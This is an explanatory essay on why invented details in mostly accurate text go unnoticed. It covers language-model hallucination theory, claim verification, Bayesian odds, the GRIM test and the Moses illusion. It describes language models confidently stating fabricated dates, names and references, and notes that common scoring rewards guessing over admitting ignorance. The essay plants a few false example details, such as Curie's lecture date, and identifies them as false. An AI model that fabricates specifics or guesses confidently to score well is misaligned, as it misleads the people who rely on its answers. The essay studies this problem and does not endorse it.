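# Fabricated details in mostly accurate text: why they are missed, and what checking against outside sources can catch

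## What an embedded fabrication is, and two ways of checking a text

An embedded fabrication is an invented detail in a text whose other statements are mostly true. It may be a date, a name, a figure, a quotation or a reference, and it counts as a fabrication whether or not anybody meant to deceive. Human authors produce such details. So do language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large collections of text to write likely continuations. The following paragraph contains one:

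> Marie Curie, a physicist and chemist, was born in Warsaw on 7 November 1867. In 1903 she shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband Pierre and with Henri Becquerel. Pierre died in 1906, and she continued their work. In 1911 she was the sole winner of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which made her the first person to win two Nobel Prizes. She gave the lecture for the second prize, "Radium and the New Concepts in Chemistry", at the Royal Academy of Sciences in Stockholm on 9 December 1911.

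The false detail is the date of the lecture. Curie's *Radium and the New Concepts in Chemistry* (1911) is dated 11 December 1911 on the Nobel Foundation's website. The Foundation's facts page, *Marie Curie*, confirms most of the rest.

A reader can test the paragraph in two ways. In a plausibility check, the reader judges a statement using only the text and what they already believe. In external verification, the reader compares the statement with a record or witness independent of the text and its author.

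The date passes a plausibility check, and nothing else in the paragraph contradicts it. Knowing more about the Nobel Prizes may even make the error harder to catch. The award ceremony falls on 10 December, according to *The Nobel Prize award ceremony 2024* (2024), and the lectures now come just before it. Stockholm University's *Listen to Nobel Laureates in Aula Magna* (2025) announced that year's physics, chemistry and economics lectures for 8 December. A well-informed reader might therefore accept 9 December and doubt the true date. In 1911, however, Curie lectured after the ceremony. E. W. Dahlgren, the Academy's president, gave the presentation speech, *Award ceremony speech* (1911), on 10 December, and Curie lectured on 11 December. The timing of Pierre Curie's lecture would not have helped the reader either, because he gave his lecture for the 1903 prize, *Radioactive substances, especially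 radium* (1905), on 6 June 1905.

External verification needs none of this background. The reader opens the printed lecture, finds 11 December at the top and has the error.

Plausibility checks catch some errors. LLMpedia's *1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry*, an encyclopedia article that OpenAI's model GPT-5-mini wrote from memory, lists Pierre Curie among the figures who greeted the award with acclaim or dispute. Anyone who knows that he had died five years earlier can reject the sentence without looking anything up, because it contradicts something they already believe. They would have no such reason to reject the date of 9 December.

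### Claims, records and verdicts

Either check has to be applied to a definite unit of text. Most of the research uses the atomic claim, the smallest statement in a text that can be true or false by itself. The last sentence about Curie contains at least four: that she gave a lecture for the second prize, that it had a certain title, that she gave it at the Academy in Stockholm, and that she gave it on 9 December 1911. Three are true, so a reader who judges the sentence as a whole may well call it right.

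*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a study of AI systems that write research reports, requires each atomic claim split from a text to be indivisible, keep its meaning, be checkable and make sense out of context. "She gave it on the 9th" doesn't make sense out of context. "The first person to win two Nobel Prizes" must not be split, because neither half means much alone.

The record has to be independent as well. A second biography that copied its date from the first cannot confirm that date. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, applied this requirement in a large audit. They had three families of language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, drew a sample, and used software to split each sampled article into at most ten atomic claims. The software then fetched evidence from Wikipedia or from a list of 133 vetted websites, searching only for the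 name of the article's subject so that the article's claims could not influence the results. Each claim was judged supported, refuted or, if the evidence did not settle it, insufficient. Any external verification can end in an insufficient verdict, which does not mean the claim is false.

### Mistakes, lies, hallucinations and false sources

Suppose a biography gives the wrong date, 9 December. The biographer may have misread an 11 in their notes, which is an honest mistake. They may have changed the date on purpose, perhaps to fit a forged letter they hope to sell, which is a lie. Or a language model may have drafted the sentence, in which case the date is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

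In false sourcing, by contrast, the statement is true but the attribution is false. A biography could give the correct date, 11 December, and credit it to a letter that Curie never wrote. Catching this requires checking the attribution as a separate claim, since checking the date alone would find no error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has its software treat "X says Y" as a checkable fact about X, even where Y is speculation.

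An existence check tests whether a cited source exists as described, and a support check tests whether it says what the text claims it says. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test set for software that looks for hallucinations, includes a category of error that only a support check would find, in which a response credits a detail to a passage that does not contain it. A statement can also pass both checks and be false. Shao (2025) recounts in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview took a real April Fool's piece about microscopic bees powering computers and presented it as fact.

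For a person checking the lecture date, it makes little difference whether the error is a mistake, a lie or a hallucination. The printed lecture contradicts 9 December regardless of who wrote that date or why, though the cause and the blame differ. Shao argues that hallucinations need their own framework because existing remedies, including fact-checking, often assume a communicator with intentions, and a model has neither beliefs nor a wish to mislead. That is a reasonable point about how to prevent false statements and whom to hold responsible for them. It matters much less for detection, because a checker can compare a date with a record without knowing what the author believed or intended. Intent can still make checking harder, because a liar who expects a check can choose details that no record covers, while a careless biographer has no reason to.

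Researchers do not agree on how much the word "hallucination" should cover. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve it for wrong answers that express no doubt. Among papers from five major conferences with the word in their titles, they found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They argue that current models write fluently by default, so fluency doesn't distinguish hallucinations from other output, while an error stated with confidence gives the reader no cue to check. They also divide hallucinations by cause. If some rewording of the question brings out the right answer, the model had the knowledge and misapplied it. Otherwise, the knowledge was probably missing or out of reach. A reader can't tell from the finished text which cause produced an error.

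### Scoring a check

Three numbers describe how well a check performs. The hit rate is the share of false claims that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that it flags. The precision of flags is the share of flagged claims that are false. The first two numbers mean little separately, because a check can get a perfect hit rate by flagging everything or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing.

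Precision depends on something outside the check, namely how many false claims the text contains. In mostly accurate text there are few. Saeed and Razniewski's companion paper *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports that in GPT-5-mini's articles one link away from the starting topic, evidence supported 94.0% of claims, refuted 2.0% and left 4.0% open. Take a text of 1,000 claims of which 20 are false, and a check with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

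| | Claims | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False | 20 | 16 |
| True | 980 | 49 |
| All | 1,000 | 65 |

Only 16 of the 65 flags are correct, a precision of about 25%, so anyone who follows them up will find about three sound claims for every bad one. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1% and the hit rate stayed the same, precision would rise to about 62%.

Checks against outside evidence have this trouble too. Saeed and Razniewski tested their software by having one person review 99 of its Wikipedia-based verdicts, 33 of each kind. That person judged only 24 of the 99 claims to be refuted, so at most 24 of the 33 "refuted" flags were right. This puts the precision of those flags at 73% or lower, though the sample was small and relied on one person's judgement. The higher figures that the two papers list under "precision", such as 97.1% for a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles, are the share of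 claims that were supported, among those the evidence could settle.

### How a language model comes to write a detail it has no record of

In the first stage of its training, a language model learns which strings of words are likely. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that carry over to new cases, but birthdays don't. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can still learn that a day and a month belong in that position, but it can't learn which ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) estimate roughly that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and in three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is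 in autumn. Later training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know, but most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with one chance in 365 of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", and the guess has to be specific, because "sometime in autumn" earns no point. If wrong answers lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% confident.

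Kalai and colleagues do not regard hallucination as inevitable, because a program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The birthday argument also does not explain all fabrications. Kalai and Vempala (2023) pointed out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, the earlier paper behind the argument, that references to articles and books tend to appear more than once in training text, so invented references need some other explanation.

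Studies of models' internal activity suggest why the result reads so smoothly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a distinct internal signal for the opening words of a refusal in two families of small models, but no comparable signal for making something up. Invention looked like an ordinary attempt to answer with the fact missing. Sometimes the model does have a signal that something is wrong. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) asked a model about made-up places, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and found internal activity that distinguished fake names from real ones perfectly. But that same activity made the words of a refusal less likely. The link between recognising a name and declining to answer seems to vary from model to model. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) adjusted a familiarity signal by hand in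 Google's Gemma-4-12B. Turning it down made the model refuse questions about well-known names every time, and turning it up made the model stop refusing questions about unknown and invented ones.

### Which details are invented, and why they are easy to look up

The invented part is usually small and specific. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers in which annotators marked each error, contains 2,419 marked errors with a median length of six words, and 8.1% are a single word. One of its error types is the "over-specific addition", a detail more exact than the evidence supports. *FactNet* (2026) sorted the wrong answers that models gave to factual questions and found that 34% confused one name with a related one, 28% swapped one date for another (such as a death date for a birth date) and 24% distorted a number. The questions were about dates, relations, quantities and places,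 so these shares partly reflect what the researchers asked.

Fabricated details also appear in quotations and references. When *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models about programming features that do not exist, the confident fabrications came with version numbers, a quotation from a vendor's manual or a troubleshooting table. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a system that answered questions about scholarly papers. The system attached wrong journal names and DOIs (permanent article identifiers) to otherwise valid references, and cited page 13 of a ten-page article. Completely invented references may be less common, since most of the hallucinated references that *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined were distorted versions of real publications.

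Precise details like these convince readers because a person who writes "9 December" or gives a page number has usually looked it up. A language model can produce the same details without looking anything up. Readers do sometimes want evidence for precise claims. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) cites earlier research in which people considered a citation necessary for sentences containing statistics, but a model can invent citations too.

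The same precision makes the detail easy to test. One document giving a different date is enough to refute "9 December 1911", and a checker can follow a DOI to see whether it leads to the named article. Vaguer embellishment is much harder to check. *SHAM-Bench* has a separate category for unsupported promotional or sentimental wording, which adds no specific fact to look up.

Precision makes a claim easier to check only if someone kept a record that the checker can reach. Curie's lecture is published on a public website, unlike most people's lectures. In the *LLMPEDIA* audit, the share of GPT-5-mini's claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from Wikipedia rose from 4.0% one link from the starting topic to 43.0% at six links, while the share refuted stayed at 2% or below. Some of the unresolved claims are surely true and others invented, but a reader with no better source than Wikipedia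 can judge them only by how plausible they sound.

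## Why plausibility cannot separate a good fabrication from a fact

Reading a claim helps a reader judge it only if false claims read differently from true ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise. It is simplest in terms of odds:

> odds that the claim is false, after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, divided by its probability if the claim is true. A ratio of 10 makes the odds that the claim is false ten times higher, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

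In the Curie example, a reader might know that she gave the lecture in December 1911 but have no idea on which day, so that all 31 days are equally likely. The biography gives 9 December. If the biographer copied the date from a sound record, the chance that it would be the 9th is 1 in 31. If the biographer picked a wrong day at random, the true date had to be some other day (30 chances in 31) and the pick had to land on the 9th out of 30 wrong days (1 in 30). The product is also 1 in 31, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. A reader who began by thinking that 2% of the book's dates were wrong should still put the chance of error at 2% for this one.

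This works out neatly because the invented date came from the same range as the true ones, which many invented details don't. One of the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai was 1 January, which looks like a default. If 5% of an author's invented birthdays fell on 1 January, against about 1 in 365 real ones, that date would have a likelihood ratio of about 18, and a 2% prior chance that the birthday was invented would rise to 27%. Readers can catch clumsy fabrications this way. A good fabrication could just as easily have been true, and if the author writes it as confidently as everything else, the style gives no clue either. Background knowledge can even push the ratio below 1, as it does in the Nobel example for a reader who knows when the lectures take place today.

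Looking up a claim adds evidence that depends on the fact itself. The date at the top of the printed lecture is 11 December, whatever date the biography gives. A correct date in the biography will match it, barring a misprint, but a wrong one will match only if the printed lecture contains the same mistake. A mismatch is therefore much more likely when the biography's date is wrong.

### One hundred claims, two of them false

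Consider an illustrative text of 100 claims, 2 of them false. One person reads it and flags whatever looks doubtful, with a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. These made-up rates are kind to the reader, who would flag a really good fabrication no more often than a true claim. Another person looks up all 100 claims, with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of either 5% or 1%. On average they get:

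| Check | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Precision of flags | Chance that an unflagged claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (30%, 10%) | 0.6 of 2 | 9.8 of 98 | 6% | 1.6% |
| Lookup (95%, 5%) | 1.9 of 2 | 4.9 of 98 | 28% | 0.1% |
| Lookup (95%, 1%) | 1.9 of 2 | 1.0 of 98 | 66% | 0.1% |

The plausibility check produces about ten flags, nearly all of them wrong. The last column, which shows the chance that a claim is false after passing each check, matters more to someone who wants to rely on the text. Each claim had a 2% chance of being false before any check. Passing the plausibility check lowers that only to 1.6%, while passing the lookup lowers it to about 0.1%.

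At a false-alarm rate of 5%, false alarms outnumber the lookup's correct flags, as in the earlier example of 1,000 claims. A perfect hit rate would raise precision only from 28% to 29%. Checking each flagged claim against a second record helps far more. The first disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19. If the second record also contradicts the claim, and its errors are independent of the first record's, the odds that the claim is false rise 19-fold again, and the probability reaches 88%. If the second record copied the first, the probability stays at 28%.

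### Checking a sample

Looking up 100 claims is a lot of work, so people check a few. If a reader picks 10 claims at random and looks them up without error, the chance of missing both fabrications is 90/100 × 89/99, or 81%. The reader would have to look up 69 claims for a 90% chance of finding at least one fabrication, and 95 for a 90% chance of finding both, which is nearly as much work as checking all 100.

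A plausibility check can help to choose which claims to look up. If the reader flags 30% of fabrications, and catches or misses each one independently, there is a 51% chance that at least one of the two fabrications is among the roughly ten flagged claims. Looking up about as many claims at random gives a 19% chance. A reader's suspicions are therefore worth following up, even though they don't reliably show which claims are false. But if the fabrications are good, the reader flags them at the same 10% rate as true claims, and the chance falls to 19%, the same as for random selection.

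### Why ten correct claims are reassuring

Most readers who find ten claims correct will trust the eleventh, and Laplace's rule of succession offers a reasonable argument for doing so. After *n* successes in *n* trials, the rule puts the probability of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten correct claims out of ten therefore give the next one a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, up from 1/2 before the reader checked any.

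It is less reassuring about the text as a whole, because under the same assumptions the chance that the other 90 claims are all true is 11/101, or about 11%.

The rule also assumes that every claim has the same unknown chance of being true, and that the reader starts with no idea what that chance is. The first assumption fails if the author invents only what they couldn't find out. Suppose that 90 of the claims in a biography are in any encyclopedia and 10 concern private conversations. The biographer copies the 90 correctly and makes up 2 of the 10. A reader who checks ten claims will probably choose ones that are easy to check, and will find all ten correct. Those checks show that the biographer copies accurately from an encyclopedia, but 2 of the 10 claims about private conversations are still false.

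A random sample avoids this only if the reader looks up every claim in it. A reader who draws a claim about a private conversation, can't find a record of it and checks a date of birth instead is again choosing claims that are easy to check.

### Why language models invent the rarest facts

A language model can fill gaps in much the same way without any plan to do so. Kalai and Vempala studied "arbitrary facts", which no one could work out from a rule or pattern, such as what a stranger had for lunch. Their theorem links how often a model invents such facts to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text.

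The argument begins with an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose 1,000 documents each contain one fact, and 200 of them contain a fact that none of the others do. If we remove one document at random, the chance that the other 999 lack its fact is 200 in 1,000. A new document should be about as likely to contain a fact that none of the 1,000 contains, so the estimate is 20%.

A model that predicts text well is roughly calibrated, meaning that the statements it produces with a given probability make up, on average, about that share of real text. If 20% of real statements don't appear in its training text, about 20% of the statements it writes won't appear there either. The training text gives the model no way to tell which of these new statements are true, and far more of the possible ones are false. For example, a person eats one lunch on a given day but could have eaten thousands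 of others. Nearly all of that 20% will therefore be false.

Kalai and Vempala prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%, where *n* is the number of training documents:

> hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

If 20% of facts are seen once, calibration is perfect, and there are a million falsehoods for every fact and a million documents, the minimum is about 19%. This version is no use for birthdays, because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one. The third term alone is then 0.82, which puts the minimum below zero.

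The theorem that Kalai and colleagues published in 2025 deals with this. It covers answers to questions, and it lets the training text include "I don't know". It assumes that the right answer to each question is a random pick from the possible ones, unrelated to the answer to any other question. For birthdays, again with a probability of at least 99%:

> error rate ≥ share of training examples seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − miscalibration

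Here *N* is the number of training examples. If 20% of them appear once and the model is perfectly calibrated, the minimum error rate is 18.9% with a billion examples but only 7.7% with a million. The rough rule that a model gets at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% were seen once therefore holds only for a very large training set. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated program whose error rate is no higher than about the share seen once, so the theory does not imply that a model must do much worse than that.

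### Writing a fact and judging one

Their 2025 proof turns on a comparison between writing statements and judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and use the language model as the judge. It accepts a statement if the probability it would give to writing that statement is above a threshold, and otherwise rejects it. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. This is a plausibility check, since the judge consults nothing except what the model has already learned. Kalai and colleagues show that

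> error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − miscalibration

For example, a model that has never seen a person's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It is right about all the errors but wrong about the true date. The true date makes up half the test, so the model's error rate as a judge is 1/2. The formula then gives a minimum error rate in writing of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the error rate of guessing one date out of 365.

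The same training also makes the inventions hard to spot. If a model matches the frequencies of real text, it should produce invented dates, surnames and page numbers in about the same proportions as real ones. How plausible such a detail looks is therefore almost no evidence of whether it is true (the likelihood ratio is near 1). The gaps that the model fills are also often the hardest to check, because a reader will struggle to find a record of a fact that appears only once in a huge collection of text, perhaps in an obituary or the minutes of a town meeting.

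### Objections to the theory

The theorems use a narrow idea of truth. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework a fact is a statement that the source of the training text could produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it wrote something true that Wikipedia lacks. The framework also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, but real facts are usually more predictable than that. Kalai and Vempala note that if many people eat predictable lunches, a model can learn their habits and invent less.

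Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts appear only once even in text collected from most of the web. Developers work hard to remove duplicates, they say, and in many kinds of data a steady share of items appears once however large the collection grows. That seems right for obituaries and meeting minutes, but they argue by analogy and did not count facts in a real training set.

The theory has had one direct test. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts at a time. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so a slope of about one half is compatible with the bound. But the size of the effect varied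 so much between kinds of model and data that Miao and Kearns use the theory only to predict whether hallucination will rise or fall, not by how much. They also tested the theory's more surprising prediction, that making a model less calibrated should reduce hallucination. They made the models overconfident about facts they had already seen by repeating a small part of the training examples, as little as 5%. Hallucination fell by up to 40%, and the reduction was significant in six of the eight set-ups. The paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", presumably Kalai and Vempala, so a replication by people with no stake in the theorem would be useful.

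The most important limit is that the bounds apply to calibrated models, and later training usually makes models less calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before that training and less so afterwards. This is why Kalai and colleagues call hallucination inevitable only for models that have not had this later training. Das and Srivastava reply that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. In their analysis, hallucination comes from "innovation", any tendency to produce statements outside the training data. If the model cannot tell true new statements from false ones, innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, and more training text alone does not remove it. Both positions can be right, because a model can stop inventing arbitrary facts by repeating only what it has seen or by declining to answer.

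A system that always declines to answer never hallucinates, as *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes, but nobody would use it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its valid answers. Good calibration doesn't prevent this loss. A model that gave every answer 75% confidence and was right 75% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores couldn't be used to decide which answers to withhold.

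The theory also leaves some fabrications unexplained, especially invented references. In a later *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that neural networks may simply be poor at storing titles, and that a database built from the same training text would be more reliable. This is a reasonable guess, and if it is right, a lookup can correct a model even when the source consulted contains nothing the model hasn't seen. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) raises a broader objection, that a model with a wrong internal picture of the world will make errors that neither calibration nor declining to answer can fix. It agrees that retrieving documents helps a great deal with individual facts, and embedded fabrications are mostly errors about individual facts.

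### The GRIM test: an internal check that can prove an error

Some internal checks catch errors much better than suspicion does. The best counterexample to the argument so far is the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Brown and Heathers (2017) devised for psychology articles in *The GRIM Test*. Psychologists often ask people to answer on a scale of whole numbers, say from 1 to 5, and publish the mean. Suppose an article reports a mean of 3.47 from 20 people. The 20 scores add up to a whole number, so the mean has to be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. A total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so the reader can tell that 3.47 is an error without seeing any data.

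If a report of 20 whole-number scores is accurate, the probability that it contains this mean is zero. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this report is accurate is therefore also zero, however much we trusted the author beforehand.

Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent articles from leading journals. Only 71 reported data that it could check. Of those, 36 contained at least one impossible mean and 16 contained several. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received them for nine. All nine had at least one reporting error, and three needed extensive corrections. This is an impressive record for an internal check, although nine articles whose authors were willing to share data are not a random sample.

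The test shows that this mean, this sample size and whole-number scores can't all be right, but not which one is wrong. If one of the 20 people had dropped out, the remaining 19 scores could add up to 66, and 66/19 rounds to 3.47. The mean would then be correct and the sample size out of date. A typing error can also produce an impossible mean, so finding one doesn't show that anybody made anything up. Somebody has to check the data to find out what happened.

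The test also loses power quickly as the sample grows. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so a mean with random decimals would fail 80% of the time. With 50 people it would fail half the time, and with 100 or more it would never fail. Averaging several questions per person has the same effect as adding people. Twenty people who answer five questions each provide 100 scores, so any two decimals are possible.

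Passing the test proves little even when the sample is small. On a scale from 1 to 5, 20 people can produce 81 different means, and all 81 pass. If an author typed decimals at random, a pass would be useful evidence, because it would make an invented mean five times less likely. But if the author invented 20 scores and averaged them, the mean would always pass, so a pass would tell a reader nothing. The same is true of dates. A reader can reject "31 November 1911" without a source because November has 30 days, but every day in December passes that check, including the 9th. Internal checks can refute some claims but cannot confirm any, because a consistent falsehood also passes them.

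### What a lookup needs

Looking up a claim is useful only if the result would differ depending on whether the claim is true. This requires a correct record that is independent of the text.

If nobody recorded a private conversation, a search for it finds nothing whether or not it took place. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the empty result should not change how likely the reader thinks the conversation is. An empty result counts against a claim only where the record ought to be complete, so it is a bad sign when a DOI is missing from the register of DOIs, but usually not when a remark is missing from a published diary. The same problem arises with language models that have search tools. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search finds nothing conclusive, the usual scoring still rewards the model for guessing.

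Suppose that, in the illustrative lookup with a false-alarm rate of 5%, half the records had copied from the text. A disagreement would be as strong evidence of an error as before, because it could only come from a record that hadn't copied. Agreement would be much weaker evidence that a claim was true, since the chance that an unflagged claim was false would be 1.1%, compared with 0.1% if all the records were independent. The additional missed errors would be in claims that seem to have been confirmed, where readers are least likely to notice them.

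When a text and an independent record disagree, the error may be in the record, and in mostly accurate text this can happen more often than an error in the text. If all the false alarms in that lookup came from faulty records, those records would cause about five true claims to be flagged for every two fabrications caught. A faulty record can also make a false claim look true if both took the error from the same source. References are especially prone to this because published papers already cite some works that don't exist, so a search for an invented article may turn up a real paper that cites it.

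## Experiments on readers who know the right answer and still miss the error

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have found that people often fail to notice when a sentence contradicts something they know. A plausibility check can therefore miss even errors that the reader has the knowledge to catch, such as the LLMpedia sentence in which Pierre Curie reacts to a prize awarded after his death.

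### The Moses illusion

The standard example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most people answer "two", even though most of them know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated it in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). They told participants that some of the questions might be faulty, and four were. According to Speckmann and Unkelbach's *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020), participants who had the relevant knowledge still answered those four as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time.

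In Erickson and Mattson's second experiment, participants judged whether the statement "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" was true or false, and the error rate fell to 26.5%. The name now came first, but the drop may also reflect the change in task, since participants were already checking the statement instead of looking for the number of animals. Buttner (2002), who tabulated twenty years of these experiments, notes that Erickson and Mattson did not think the sentence's focus was the underlying cause of the illusion.

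Their third experiment varied the name. More people missed the error when the name was closer in meaning to Noah, and with "Nixon" the illusion disappeared. Buttner's table gives an error rate of 35.8% for the basic version in this experiment, whereas Speckmann and Unkelbach give 52.3%. The higher figure looks like a copying slip, because it is the same as the one for the first experiment.

Their published article contains a clearer slip. Although both specialise in the Moses illusion, they swapped Noah and Moses when discussing their test of participants' knowledge. They wrote that people might recognise that "it was not Noah who took two animals on the Ark" and yet be unable to produce the correct name, "Moses".

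### Paying people to notice

Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people give the wrong answer because they don't care enough to read closely. They used 40 multiple-choice questions, 20 of them altered like the ark question. The options for that question were "two", a wrong number, "can't say" and "don't know". The instructions explained that "can't say" was the right choice for a question with no answer, so the correct response was always on the screen. The 98 students in the first experiment still chose the "Moses" answer (such as "two") for an average of 9.74 of the 20 altered questions.

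In a second experiment, with 200 people online, the researchers followed the multiple-choice questions by asking directly which biblical figure took the animals on the ark, and did the same for the other 39 items. Participants knew the key fact 73% of the time. Excluding the items they didn't know reduced the rate of Moses answers only from 54% to 52%, so ignorance explains very little of the illusion.

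Two further experiments, with 613 students in all, added money. One group had no incentive. The others gained 15 or 30 cents for each right answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one, so the best-paid group could earn up to €12 on top of a €4 fee. A "don't know" cost nothing. These are the combined averages for the 20 altered questions:

| Stake per answer | "Moses" answers | Correctly rejected | "Don't know" |
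|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.92 | 8.75 | 1.75 |
| 15 cents | 8.24 | 8.96 | 2.28 |
| 30 cents | 7.78 | 9.13 | 2.37 |

People gave about one fewer Moses answer each when the stake was higher, and over half of that drop came from people choosing "don't know". The rise in correct answers was not statistically significant. The drop in Moses answers was significant in only one of the two experiments, but it was also significant when Speckmann and Unkelbach combined them. The higher stake seems to have made people more cautious about answering but not much better at noticing the errors.

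The best-paid group rejected 46% of the altered questions and 11% of the sound ones. The made-up reader in the earlier example caught only 30% of errors, with nearly the same false-alarm rate. Even at the group's rates, only about 8% of the claims rejected would be false in a text where 2% of all claims are false. These students also had advantages that an ordinary reader lacks, since the instructions told them to expect faulty questions and half the questions were faulty.

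### Where a false detail is safest

Most people who answer "two" probably fail to notice the wrong name, rather than noticing it and politely answering the question they think the speaker meant. In 1991, Reder and Kusbit told some participants to answer literally and others to ignore small mistakes. If people were noticing the mistakes and overlooking them, the second task should have been harder because it involved an extra step, but it was easier. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments, "can't say" was an acceptable answer throughout, so participants didn't have to overlook an error to be polite.

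The best-supported explanation, partial matching, comes from Lynne Reder's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. On this account, readers compare only some parts of a sentence with what they remember, and accept it once enough of them match. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received divine commands involving water, and the animals, the pairs and the ark all belong to the right story. These other words activate the memory so strongly that readers miss the wrong name. Similar sounds also make an error easier to miss. People readily answer a question about Louis Armstrong's famous words when he stepped onto the moon, though they know he was a jazz musician.

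If the partial matching account is right, readers are most likely to miss a false detail when it is closely related to the true one and the details around it are correct. The confusions between related names that were so common in *FactNet*'s sample fit this description well.

A second explanation is shallow processing. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* describes a mental shortcut in which people form a "good enough" version of the sentence and answer automatically. Hsu and Kaiser, in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, describe a related and common view that people rely more on what they expect a sentence to mean than on its actual words. If so, readers would be most likely to miss a false detail in a text they skim for the gist.

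If the shortcut were only a way of saving effort, offering money should have helped more than it did. Speckmann and Unkelbach therefore keep the partial matching explanation but reject the idea that laziness drives it. But ease of reading does seem to matter. Song and Schwarz found in 2008 that people fell for the illusion less often when the question was harder to read. Fluent prose has the opposite effect, which is a problem for readers of text by language models.

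The third account concerns attention. "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the ark" directs readers to the number, while "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind" directs them to the name. Readers notice and remember the focused part of a sentence better, so they should be most likely to miss a false detail in a part that isn't the point of the sentence, such as an opening clause. Later research found that focus does affect the illusion, regardless of whether Erickson and Mattson considered it the root cause.

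These accounts are compatible, since partial matching explains which wrong details readers miss and attention explains where in a sentence they miss them. Together they suggest how an error could get past someone who knows the truth. For example, a biography might say, "After the death of her husband Henri in 1906, Curie continued their work." Henri was the first name of her fellow laureate Becquerel, and it appears in the opening clause of a sentence that is otherwise correct. A reader who knows that her husband was called Pierre could easily miss the error.

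Marsh and Yang (2017) point out that accepting a close match makes sense because everyday speech is full of errors, and that people become less tolerant as errors become more blatant. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested people on errors in their own field. Speckmann and Unkelbach summarise the result as a weaker illusion among experts, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who relies on professional reviewers.

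### Errors planted in stories

A missed error can also affect what people say later. In 2003, Marsh, Meade and Roediger had participants read several short stories containing statements about the real world, some of them false, and then take a general-knowledge test. Some participants read a neutral version of a given statement, which showed how often people gave the wrong answer without having read it in the story. Researchers who use this method keep the number of errors low so that readers don't become suspicious, which makes the stories more like mostly accurate text than like a quiz in which half the questions are faulty.

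Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, added a test of participants' knowledge two weeks before the reading. The stories then included errors such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. On the final test, people gave the stories' wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly on the first test, including some they had answered with the highest confidence. The stories misled people as much about facts they had known as about facts they hadn't.

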